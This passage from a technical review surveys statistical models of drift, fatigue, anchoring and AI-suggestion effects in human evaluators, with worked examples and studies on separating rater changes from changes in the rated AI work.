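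Uto compared the models with WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new scores, with lower values being better. For the ten ordinary evaluators, the time link lowered WAIC from 3,152 to 3,134. With 1,340 scores, that drop makes the average score only about 0.7% more probable. Giving each evaluator their own steps lowered WAIC by 123 points, nearly seven times as much, although shared steps did slightly better on a second criterion, WBIC. Here, too, every model had a separate severity for each day. Six of the ten ordinary evaluators showed little or no drift, so a static model might have predicted their scores about as well.

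### When discrimination changes too

Severity can stay constant while an evaluator gets better or worse at telling good from bad. Uto's model can't represent this, because differences in quality affect the scores equally strongly in every period. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let this strength, or discrimination, change with an item's position in the sequence:

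log(discrimination) = scale + evaluator + curve(position)

The first two terms allow for differences between rating scales and between evaluators. All evaluators share the same smooth curve, which rises if people warm up or learn and falls if they tire.

The model also lets the previous item influence the current score. An evaluator's severity towards an item equals their usual severity, plus ρ(r) times the previous item's quality, plus a random reaction to the current item. If ρ(r) is positive, the evaluator is stricter after a good item. Apart from this effect, severity does not drift, so the model complements Uto's rather than replacing it.

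Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on simulated exams with 30 candidates, five evaluators and 30 rating scales. Three evaluators scored each candidate. In half of the simulations, order had no effect. In the other half, discrimination changed over the sequence and three of the five evaluators reacted to the previous candidate. The researchers also varied whether candidates formed one group or two, and generated ten datasets for each of the four combinations. The table shows the average error in the candidates' estimated ability.

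| Simulated data | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|
| No order effects, one group | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| No order effects, two groups | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| Order effects, one group | 0.885 | 0.751 |
| Order effects, two groups | 1.033 | 0.840 |

Using the dynamic model where it was needed reduced the error by 15% to 19%, while using it unnecessarily increased the error by 2% to 5%. However, the simulated order effects were very large. The strongest had a ρ of 1, so a candidate one standard deviation above average made the evaluator 2.4 units stricter towards the next one. With weaker effects, the model would reduce the error by less, but using it unnecessarily would still increase the error by the same amount.

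The researchers then fitted the model to data from 100 people, who each smelled ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each one was. Discrimination rose from 0.86 times its average at the first odour to 1.10 times at the eighth or ninth, then fell slightly to 1.05. The rise is fairly clear, but the fall is weak evidence of fatigue because in the simulations the curve was least certain near the end of the sequence. The rise shows that people's ratings came to separate the odours more sharply along the scale they all shared, but not that people became more accurate, since an odour has no correct pleasantness.

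Order effects contributed little to the fit. A static model that allowed for individual reactions to particular odours had a WAIC about 1,500 points lower than a simpler static model. Adding order effects lowered the WAIC by another 14 points. With a different assumption about how appealing the odours were overall, the model with order effects fitted worse than the static one.

A second dataset contains scores for 30 dental students in a clinical exam, but doesn't record the order in which evaluators saw them. Mignemi and colleagues used the order in the data file instead. With otherwise identical assumptions, adding order effects lowered WAIC by 24 points, more than in the odour data, where the order was known. The file may follow the true order, or the extra terms may have fitted some other pattern, so a better fit alone doesn't establish that evaluators changed. In both datasets, the individual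 estimates of ρ(r) were too uncertain to rule out zero.

Another limitation is that all evaluators share one curve, which stays flat if half of them improve while the other half tire. The researchers found in preliminary simulations that estimating a separate curve for each evaluator would take many more items and rating scales.

### Tracking accuracy with a particle filter

When items have right answers, an analyst can track accuracy directly. A particle filter does this with a large set of guesses, called particles, about an evaluator's current accuracy. With each new judgement, it goes through three steps:

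1. Predict. Each particle moves up or down by a small random amount, because accuracy may have changed since the last item.
2. Weight. Each particle receives a weight equal to the probability it gave to what the evaluator then did. After a correct answer, a particle at 90% has a weight of 0.9. After a mistake, it has a weight of 0.1.
3. Resample. The filter draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so poor guesses die out and good ones multiply. Without this step, a handful of particles would soon hold almost all the weight.

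Suppose there are only three particles, with accuracies of 90%, 75% and 60%. Their average is 75%. After a mistake, their weights are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the weighted average falls to 69%. After a correct answer, it would instead rise to 77%.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) presents a version that works without gold items. The method estimates each annotator's accuracy at every step and uses these estimates to choose whom to ask about the next item. It predicted the true labels significantly better than a majority vote of all annotators, while collecting fewer labels, and its estimates tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well.

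The static Dawid-Skene model also beat the majority vote on Phrase Detectives, by giving more weight to better players. Beating the majority vote therefore doesn't show that a model needs to let accuracy vary over time. The fair comparison is with a static model that weights evaluators unequally.

Working without gold items also weakens the evidence from each judgement, as it does in knowledge tracing. If colleagues' answers make it 80% likely that the evaluator was wrong, the weight of a particle with 60% accuracy rises by a factor of 1.7 relative to one with 90% accuracy, compared with a factor of 4 when the mistake is certain.

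A system that always sends items to the evaluator it estimates to be best may never detect that another has recovered. An evaluator who receives no items produces no new data, and the predict step only makes the estimate for that evaluator more uncertain. The system should therefore occasionally send items to the others too.

### Noise against lag

Every filter needs an assumption about how fast accuracy can change. A simplified filter that keeps only one number shows what this assumption does:

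new estimate = old estimate + g × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, and g sets how far each answer moves the estimate. If accuracy follows a random walk with a typical step of s per item, the best g eventually settles at the value satisfying g²/(1 − g) = s²/0.16, where 0.16 is the variance of a single answer at 80% accuracy. A slow drift of about 2 percentage points per item gives a g of 0.05, and a fast drift of about 9 points gives 0.20.

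The evaluator from the earlier example, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% halfway through a task, now has a task with 20 gold items and gets items 4, 12, 14, 15 and 18 wrong. Both filters start at 80%.

| After gold item | True accuracy | Estimate with slow drift | Estimate with fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| 15 | 60% | 74% | 51% |
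| 20 | 60% | 75% | 71% |

The fast filter's estimate drops by 18 points after a single unlucky mistake on item 4. It falls quickly during the real decline but overshoots, and two correct answers at the end bring it back up to 71%. The slow filter's estimate barely changes after item 4, but after item 20 it is still 75%, the same as a static model would give for 15 correct answers out of 20.

Over many such evaluators, the two filters make errors of similar size for different reasons. Ten items after the fall, the slow estimate is 14 points too high on average, and chance adds a standard deviation of 7 points. The fast estimate is only 3 points too high on average, but chance adds a standard deviation of 16 points. The typical total error is 16 points for the slow filter and 17 for the fast one. Setting g to 0.10 reduces the typical error to about 14 points, still nearly half the size of the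 fall.

No setting can make up for a lack of gold items, so a team can only choose which error it prefers. The fast filter is better for raising an alarm that somebody will check, and the slow one is better for weighting an evaluator's vote when changes are gradual. Pooling data across evaluators helps with both, because it can show how fast people usually drift.

### Confusion matrices that move

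A single accuracy figure can't show whether an evaluator is missing more flaws or rejecting more good outputs. In *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012) instead track a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices, much as Dawid and Skene's does, but it estimates a new matrix after every judgement instead of one for the whole task.

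It does so in two passes. The forward pass goes through a person's judgements in order, like the filter above, but works on the log-odds of each answer. The backward pass then goes from the last judgement to the first and revises each estimate using the judgements that came after it. For a steady random walk, this second pass nearly halves the variance of the estimates in the middle of the sequence. The backward pass suits an audit of stored data, but it can't help with a decision about the latest item, because no later judgements exist yet.

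The method also uses the data to set the speed of drift. When an answer makes a person's behaviour harder to predict, the assumed drift increases for the next step. Suppose the model gives one answer a 90% probability, the person gives a different answer, and the probability falls to 85%. The variance of the answer, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.13, and the difference of 0.04 becomes the variance of the next step. If the person answers as expected, the variance falls and the assumed drift is zero. The analyst does not have to choose a speed, but one careless slip makes the filter more sensitive to the next answer.

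Simpson and colleagues applied the method to Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers looked at telescope images and scored how likely each one was to show an exploding star. They plotted the changes for four volunteers, each with more than 20,000 judgements:

- One drifted a little at first and then only fluctuated.
- One moved steadily away from the highest score, for supernovae and other objects alike.
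- One changed sharply in how they scored objects that were not supernovae, and later returned to about the same place.
- One hardly changed at first, then shifted suddenly for non-supernovae and remained fairly stable.

The second volunteer's pattern looks like growing severity, since the high scores became rarer whatever the object was.

The researchers attribute the earliest changes partly to the estimates moving away from the prior, and note that an unusually easy image can cause a small fluctuation. They consider the long trends more likely to be real. A group of volunteers who scored much as the project's designers intended appeared only late in the data, perhaps because people had learned. But the designers were also changing the interface and instructions, so the volunteers' tools may have improved rather than their judgement.

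These plots show that the method can describe change, but not that it produces better labels than a static model. Simpson (2014), in *Combined Decision Making with Multiple Agents*, tested the dynamic method further on simulated agents and the Galaxy Zoo data. The thesis reports that its methods as a whole were more accurate than the alternatives, but some of those methods are static, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the matrices change over time.

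The main weakness of these models for AI oversight is that they have little data on rare labels. In one part of the Galaxy Zoo data, Simpson and colleagues had 48,791 observations of ordinary objects and only 5,134 of supernovae, so they knew less about how volunteers responded to supernovae. An evaluator who approves an agent's actions may see one harmful action in a hundred. The probability of missing harm is then the most important part of the confusion matrix, but it is estimated from the least data. Adding harmful gold items would improve the estimate but might change the evaluator's behaviour.

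The dynamic method has one practical advantage for projects with hidden repeats. The static version excludes a person's second judgement of an item because it is likely to be correlated with the first. The dynamic version can treat the two as separate evidence if enough other items lie between them.

### Attention that returns after a break

A random walk can follow a recovery once the results come in, but it can't predict one. An attention-aware model builds the recovery in by separating skill from attention:

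P(correct) = a × skill + (1 − a) × guess

Here a is the probability that the evaluator is paying attention to an item. It falls with time since the last break and returns to its starting value after a rest. Suppose an evaluator is right 90% of the time when paying attention (their skill) and 50% of the time when not (their guess rate). If a falls from 1 to 0.7 over an hour, their accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. In a weighted vote, their answers should then have a log-odds weight of 1.27 instead of 2.20.

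This evaluator has the same overall accuracy as an attentive one with a skill of 78%. Very easy gold items can distinguish the two, because an attentive person gets nearly all of them right, while someone with an a of 0.7 gets only about 85%. The log should also include the time of every break. If evaluators take a break whenever their attention slips, the model will underestimate how far attention would have fallen without one.

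Attention can also lapse suddenly. The CIFAR-10H annotator whose accuracy dropped to about 15% for some 20 images was doing little better than guessing, which would give 10% with ten kinds of object. A version of the model with two states, attentive and inattentive, fits such a lapse better than one with a gradual decline. After each item, the annotator has a small chance of switching to the other state, so lapses last for a while and then end.

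The same idea works for severity:

severity = b(r, day) + f × (hours since the last break)

The first term follows Uto's random walk from day to day, and the second resets to zero after every break. This suits the data from the English mammogram readers, whose recall rate partly recovered after breaks, although a curve that levels off would fit the data better than a straight line.

### Choosing among the models

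An analyst should fit a static model alongside any of these, since it is simpler and often predicts about as well.

| Model | What changes | Data needed | Recovery after rest | When a static model predicts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model with a separate severity per period | Each evaluator's severity | Many scores per evaluator in every period, plus link items or separate random orders | Visible if periods begin and end at breaks, but not predicted | Severity is steady, or each period has few scores |
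| Uto's random walk | Each evaluator's severity, gradually | The same, with fewer scores per period | As above | s(r) is small, or only the quality of the items matters |
| Dynamic model of Mignemi and colleagues | Discrimination, shared by all; the pull of the previous item | The true order of the items and several ratings per item | No | Order has little effect |
| Particle filter | Each evaluator's accuracy | Gold items or colleagues' labels, in order | Only if the predict step takes breaks into account | Accuracy is steady, or changes faster than gold items arrive |
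| Moving confusion matrices | The probability of each answer for each true label | Long sequences with enough items of every label | Followed once results arrive, but not predicted | One label is rare, or each evaluator has few judgements |
| Attention-aware model | The probability of paying attention | Times of breaks and some very easy gold items | Yes | Sessions are short, or attention stays constant |

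## Measuring and modelling anchoring and order effects

Evaluators who don't drift may still be subject to anchoring. Their judgement of an item may shift towards the previous item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). It may also shift towards a displayed score or AI suggestion. The first items in a task may set an evaluator's personal scale, so that someone who starts with excellent answers marks ordinary ones down for a while. A team can shuffle items and hide suggestions, but each evaluator will still see some items first.

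### A logistic model

One equation covers most of this:

log-odds(favourable) = q − b + a × previous + s × suggestion + p × position

Here q is the item's quality and b is the evaluator's severity. "Previous" is +1 if the evaluator judged the last item favourably and −1 if not. "Suggestion" is +1 if the AI recommends approval, −1 if it recommends rejection and 0 if the evaluator sees no suggestion. "Position" is the number of items since the session began. A positive value of a means assimilation and a negative value means contrast.

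Suppose an evaluator would approve an answer half the time, so the log-odds are 0. If s is 0.8, a favourable suggestion raises the chance of approval to 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 31%. For a good answer that the evaluator would otherwise approve 90% of the time, the chances are 95% and 80%. Suggestions therefore move borderline judgements most, but an unfavourable one still doubles the chance that the evaluator rejects the good answer, from 10% to 20%.

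Ordinary logistic regression can fit the model once the analyst has a measure of q. This can be an expert's verdict or the average verdict of colleagues who saw the items in other orders and without suggestions. If the colleagues saw the same suggestions, their average already includes the pull of those suggestions. To capture a personal scale, the analyst can add the average quality of all the items the evaluator has seen so far as a predictor.

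### Contrast in labels, assimilation in scores

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted a version of the regression without suggestions to existing crowdsourced data. Workers judged whether one sentence follows from another in one task, and which of two events happened first in a second. Both tasks showed contrast, meaning that answers tended to differ from the previous one. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, a judgement that would otherwise be 50/50 would repeat the previous answer 48% of the time in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. The workers may have expected answers to alternate, as in the gambler's fallacy, or the previous item may have changed how the next one looked, and the regression can't distinguish these explanations.

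Workers who scored translations on a 100-point slider showed assimilation instead. If the previous score was one standard deviation higher, reliable workers scored the next translation 0.03 standard deviations higher. This effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still settling on a scale at the start. Among workers whose data failed quality control, it was 0.19 and did not fade. In a fourth task, rating the emotions in news headlines, the better workers showed no significant effect. They gave six other ratings between one rating of a given emotion and the next, which may have removed the earlier rating's influence.

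Mathur and colleagues also report a larger figure for translations. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. The regression coefficient of 0.03 would produce a gap of about 0.07. Part of the mismatch arises because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. The regression measures a translation's quality by the workers' average score, which includes the previous translation's shared influence on them, so 0.03 is probably too low. The gap of 0.18 isn't adjusted for the quality of the current translation, so it includes any chance resemblance between neighbours. Giving each worker a separate random order would have removed both problems.

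Questions about the same item can influence each other too. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When people answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next, they labelled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 28.2% if it came second. An earlier experiment they cite found a much larger difference, 46.6% against 39.3%. Other participants in the 2023 study answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. Each label was less common when its question came second, at 31.8% instead of 33.5% for hate speech and 54.4% instead of 59.0% for offensive language. Fatigue could explain this as well as anchoring could, because people had already labelled all their tweets once before they started the second question.

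### Influence, or a run of similar items

Successive judgements also resemble each other when successive items are similar. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, analysed a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. Users gave an average of 2.72 stars just after rating a very poor film and 4.16 just after a very good one. Nearly all of this 1.44-star gap comes from the films rather than from assimilation, because users who had just rated a poor film mostly went on to rate another poor one. Compared with each film's own average, the next rating was only 0.05 stars lower after a very poor film and 0.03 stars higher after a very good one, which shrinks the gap to 0.09 stars.

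Yang and colleagues also correlated each user's successive ratings. More than 70% of users had a positive correlation, compared with fewer than half after the researchers shuffled each user's ratings. However, shuffling breaks up runs of similar films as well as removing any influence of one rating on the next. Adjusting for each film's average doesn't remove the effect of personal taste. A fan of westerns who rates five in a row will rate them above their averages even without anchoring.

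If the items come in random order, the previous item's quality is unrelated to the current item's. When the order isn't random, the next item can be used as a check, because the evaluator hasn't seen it yet, so it can't affect the current judgement. If judgements correlate as strongly with the next item's quality as with the previous item's, the correlation comes from neighbouring items being alike.

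Even when items are in random order, drift in an evaluator's strictness can look like an effect of the previous judgement. Suppose an evaluator's approval rate falls from 60% to 40% halfway through a task of equally good items. Over the whole task, they approve 52% of items that follow an approval and 48% of those that follow a rejection, even if no item influences the next. This difference is as large as the contrast in the sentence task, but in the opposite direction. Replacing the previous judgement in the equation with the previous item's quality, as Mignemi and colleagues do, fixes this, because in a random order that quality is unrelated to how strict the evaluator has become.

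A team whose older ratings were collected in a fixed order can collect a new batch in random order and use it to estimate a correction. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) takes this approach with ratings of AI responses to work tasks. Anything else that changed between the two batches, such as the mix of evaluators, will also affect the correction.

### Reference scores

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested how a displayed number affects ratings. They asked 77 crowd workers to rate the readability and coherence of chatbot replies, using any numbers they liked. About half the workers also saw a reference reply with a stated value of 100. The rest saw neither the reply nor the number.

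| Questions | Average rating without reference | With reference | Consistency on readability, without → with | Consistency on coherence, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| On separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

Workers who saw the reference gave ratings closer to 100, and in three of four comparisons they were more consistent with one another. But an open-ended scale has no unit of its own, and a value of 100 for a known reply gives workers one, so their higher ratings need not be a mistake. Santhanam and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the reference text. An experiment could separate them by showing one group the text alone and another group the text with a value of 50.

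### AI suggestions

Unlike an arbitrary number, an AI's suggestion is often right, so following it can be sensible. Its influence is easiest to see when the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared evaluators who had various kinds of AI assistance with unaided ones. When the AI was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict lowered the log-odds of a correct label by 0.77, enough to reduce an evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 52%. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score lowered the log-odds by 0.36, and seeing a verdict alone had no significant effect. A coefficient of 0.8 is therefore realistic, at least for suggestions that come with an argument.

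People differ in how far they follow suggestions, so the model should give each evaluator their own value of s. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), evaluators with negative attitudes to AI changed its labels more often. They changed more correct labels, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's mistakes. The same experiment found no sign that the accuracy of the first few suggestions had a lasting effect, so early experience of an AI doesn't always determine how much people rely on it later.

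### Better judgement or a shared anchor

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave professional translators English-to-German translations in which a GPT-4-based system had already marked likely errors. The translators could keep, remove or add marks before scoring each translation from 0 to 100. They kept most of the system's marks. The correlation between two translators' scores was 0.53, compared with 0.38 for translators who worked without the system's marks. For scores calculated from the translators' marks instead, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but much of that increase is automatic because both translators started from the same marks.

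The rise in the scores people assigned themselves has two possible explanations. Suppose each score is the sum of the translation's true quality and a personal error. The marks may have reduced the personal errors, or they may have added an error that everybody shares. Either can produce the observed agreement:

| Situation | Agreement between evaluators | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
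| No AI marks | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Marks nearly halve the variance of personal errors | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Marks add a shared error, with a third of the variance of unaided scores | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Agreement alone can't distinguish the last two rows, so we need a standard that the marks haven't influenced. Zouhar and colleagues used detailed expert annotations made without AI help. Assisted scores correlated with these annotations better than unaided scores did, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

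The experiment also included deliberately damaged translations in which the damage was left unmarked. Assisted translators marked the damage 71% of the time and unaided ones 56%, so the assisted group were not just accepting the AI's marks. However, their scores were less sensitive to the damage. They scored the damaged version below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided translators. Assisted translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after, so noticing an error the AI had missed made them more sceptical. The share of marks they changed stayed constant over the task, which is evidence against growing reliance on the AI.

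The marks also made people stricter. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, and marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63. Some of the extra errors must be real, since unaided translators missed 44% of the planted errors. But a GPT-4 translation system ranked first under both the assisted scores and the GPT-4-based marker, and the researchers warn that the method favours systems built on the same model.

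The danger is greatest when the labels are then used to evaluate the AI that suggested them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without a language model's suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions shifted towards them, and the same model scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated it against those workers' labels. Suggestions didn't significantly change how many workers failed the comprehension checks, so the shift wasn't obviously due to carelessness. These themes have no agreed right answer, so nobody can show that the assisted labels were worse, but they are no longer an independent test of the model.

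### Hiding some suggestions at random

Evaluators would often agree with a good AI even without seeing its suggestions, so the rate at which they accept suggestions overstates the anchoring effect. Hiding the suggestion on a random share of items corrects for this. The approval rates below are invented.

| AI recommends | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 84% | 76% |
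| Rejection | 30% | 41% |

A regression on the middle column alone, with no measure of quality, would estimate s at 1.25. Comparing the columns lowers the estimate to about 0.5, because evaluators would have approved most of the good answers anyway. Detecting the difference in the top row with 80% power takes about 390 answers in each of its two cells, so a team will usually have to pool answers from several evaluators.

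This comparison measures how far the AI's suggestions shift evaluators' judgements, but not whether the shift does harm. To test for harm, the team needs gold items on which the AI is wrong as well as ones on which it is right. An evaluator who treats a suggestion as a claim to check will follow right suggestions more readily than wrong ones, while one who is simply anchored will move equally far towards both.

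A team can also ask evaluators for their judgement before showing them the suggestion. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* accepts that this removes the anchor, but points out that people must then score long answers against complex criteria without support. It proposes that experts decide which pieces of information an answer should contain, and that the AI then searches the answers for those pieces.

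### Scales set by the first items

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied personal scales with a simple task. Workers saw circles one at a time and rated each one's size relative to the whole set, from 1 for the smallest tenth to 10 for the largest tenth, without being able to go back. In a test where, across 240 workers, five circles appeared in every possible order, scores for the first circle were closer to the middle. Small circles scored lower, and the largest scored higher, when they came later.

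In another experiment, two groups of 25 people judged the same five large circles. The group that had first seen five small circles gave an average score of 8.99, while the group that had first seen the same large circles gave 6.78. Most of this gap reflects the task rather than bias, because people were asked for each circle's place in the whole set, and the correct averages were 8 and 5.5. The result shows how quickly people can build a scale from a few items, but not that they would do so with a rubric that defines each score. A better sign that people's scales shift is that the second group's average for the large circles fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second.

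Wang and Pananjady assume that the score for the item in position t is

score = r/(t + 1) + noise

where r is the item's rank among those seen so far, counting from the worst. The first item scores about 0.5 whatever its quality. For an evaluator who knows nothing about the items to come, this is the rule with the smallest expected squared error. It can still put items in the wrong order:

| Position | True rank (4 is best) | Rank so far | Score without noise |
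|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 |

The fourth item ranks last by score, although it is better than the first. Workers made the same mistake with a similar sequence of five circles. Of 50 workers, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored the two in the wrong order.

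The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For the t-th item, the algorithm finds the rank r, from 1 to t, for which r/(t + 1) is closest to the item's score, and inserts the item at that rank. The fourth item's score of 0.40 matches 2/5, so it goes in second place, just above the first item, and the order is then correct. For experienced evaluators, the algorithm uses r/(n₀ + t + 1), as if they had already seen n₀ items. The larger n₀ is, the less the correction changes the raw order.

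In simulations that followed the model's own formula, the correction did better than the raw scores, especially for early items and when noise was low. Results with real workers were mixed. Across all 120 orders of five circles, the raw scores ranked the circles well and the algorithm overcorrected, particularly when n₀ was small. The algorithm did better than the raw scores in the two experiments with specially arranged orders, although the one with ten circles required an n₀ of 5 or 10. The correction therefore helps when the order is misleading but can otherwise make the results worse. It also ignores the influence of the previous item, and Wang and Pananjady recommend using it to prompt a second look at the scores rather than to replace them.

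The correction matters less for evaluators who judge hundreds of items, because by item 200, r/(t + 1) is close to the item's true percentile and only the early scores are suspect. A simpler remedy is to begin with practice items that span the full range of quality and discard their scores. In the annoying-phrase study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items, which is consistent with only the early scores being suspect.

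### Why knowledge tracing misses anchoring

Standard knowledge tracing has no input for what the evaluator saw beforehand or what was on the screen, so it can only treat a mistake caused by the previous item as a slip or a failed guess.

Suggestions cause a more serious error. An evaluator who can't spot the fault but copies an AI that is right on 90% of gold items will also be right on 90% of them. With the earlier guess rate of 0.5 and slip rate of 0.1, the model predicts the same accuracy for someone who has mastered the skill. Estimated mastery will therefore usually be close to 1, even though the evaluator would be guessing without the suggestions.

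The remedy is to let the guess rate depend on the suggestion. Suppose unskilled evaluators are right 90% of the time when the suggestion is right and 10% when it is wrong, while skilled ones are right 90% of the time either way. A correct answer then leaves the odds of mastery unchanged if the suggestion was right, and multiplies them by nine if it was wrong. Without any suggestion, the factor was 1.8. Gold items with wrong suggestions are therefore the most informative about skill. The guess and slip rates can depend on the previous item's quality in the same way. A neural network could learn both effects from data, but only if the log contains every suggestion and the order of the items.

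## Checking that the evaluator changed, and not the work

Suppose evaluators approve 73% of an AI system's answers in one week and 50% in the next. The answers may have become worse, or the evaluators may have become stricter. If the two weeks have no items in common, we can't tell which from the approvals alone.

### Two explanations with the same predictions

When all tasks are equally difficult, the approval formula reduces to

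log-odds(approval) = quality − severity

Take any estimates that fit both weeks, and add a constant k to every quality and every severity in the second week:

(quality + k) − (severity + k) = quality − severity

Every prediction stays the same, so the new estimates fit exactly as well as the old ones, however many answers the evaluators judge. In the example, the log-odds of approval fall from 1 to 0. Quality may have stayed at 1 while severity rose from 0 to 1. Setting k to −1 gives the opposite explanation, in which severity stayed at 0 and quality fell from 1 to 0.

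Software will still report a single answer, because it fixes the scale by convention. Uto's exam-linking model sets the first rater's severity to zero. If an analyst does this separately in each period and that rater drifts, the drift will show up in everyone else's estimates. A prior that centres quality on zero every week attributes the whole fall to severity. Uto notes that linking is unnecessary if the people, tasks and raters have the same distributions in both periods. A team can achieve this for stored answers by assigning them to weeks at random, but not for answers that the AI system has not produced yet.

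Link items, which are earlier answers that evaluators rate again, show whether a change in ratings comes from the evaluators or from the work. Suppose that in the second week the same evaluators also re-rate 400 of the first week's answers, mixed in with the new ones. For simplicity, suppose also that all answers within a week are equally good.

| Answers | Approved in week 1 | Approved in week 2 | Change in log-odds |
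|---|---|---|---|
| New each week | 73% | 50% | −1.0 |
| From week 1, judged twice | 73% | 62% | −0.5 |

The re-rated answers are the same as before, so their lower ratings mean that the evaluators' severity has risen by 0.5. The other half of the fall comes from worse answers. The margin of error on that rise in severity is about 0.3 either way. With only 50 re-rated answers, it would be more than 0.8, which is too wide to rule out no change in the evaluators. The method also assumes that a re-rated answer keeps its quality, which is false for an answer about current events that has gone out of date.

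### One re-rated idea per person

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a re-rated item to test whether an AI system had improved. They asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10, then tuned the system to these ratings. Typically about three weeks later, they asked the same researchers to rate the six ideas the system now ranked highest. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea.

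The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the score for the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each person's change in score for the human idea, the apparent gain disappeared, and the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than before (95% confidence interval 0.77 lower to 0.45 higher).

But the evidence for drift is weak. The rise in the human idea's ratings was not statistically significant, and an individual's rating would have had to move by 4.4 points to count as a real change.

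On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, so these were link items too. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the second-round ideas scored 0.57 points higher. If the gain across all the ideas was only 0.29, ratings of the repeated AI ideas can hardly have changed. This suggests that standards were steady and the system did improve. But the system chose its second-round ideas using the first-round ratings, so it may have kept some that had scored high by chance, and those scores would tend to fall the second time. Several control ideas per person, chosen in advance, would have given a clearer answer.

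### The interviewing agent

Average scores can also change because different people are judging. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had four people look for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items, one found 7 and another found 42.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as latency and audio quality. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch after that. Reviewer C scored part of one batch.

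The average score hardly moved, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. But B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches. Ignoring sampling noise, a change in the average score has two parts:

change in average = change in the agent + sum over reviewers of (change in share × reviewer's offset)

Reviewer A scored the whole 9 May batch, and B scored 43% of the 10 August batch. The adjusted score rose by 0.48 between those dates, so the formula gives 0.48 + 0.43 × (−0.79) = 0.14, close to the observed rise of 0.13. B's arrival hid most of the improvement. Over the whole period, the adjusted and smoothed score rose by 0.53 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07. A's scores alone show a similar trend, so the result does not depend on the adjustment.

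A single offset per reviewer would still be misleading, because the gap between reviewers A and B varied by criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. Despite being stricter on both, B flagged fewer critical failures. They disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

Batches scored by both reviewers show how the reviewers differ, but not whether they drift together. The gap between A and B stayed between 0.53 and 0.90 in all nine of these batches, so neither moved far without the other. But if both became more lenient by the same amount (the constant k again), scores would rise exactly as if the agent had improved. Re-scoring some of the spring recordings in August would have distinguished greater leniency from better work.

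The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last software release. Zhang and Esposito suggest that it came from a delayed effect of that release, an unrecorded change to the agent or a different mix of candidates. Two reviewers adjusting their standards as they began working together could also produce such a jump.

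The candidates did change. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who were referred fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's.

Support tickets provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This supports the direction of the change but not its size, because candidates' readiness to complain may also have changed. Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement, since the firm had no unevaluated agent for comparison.

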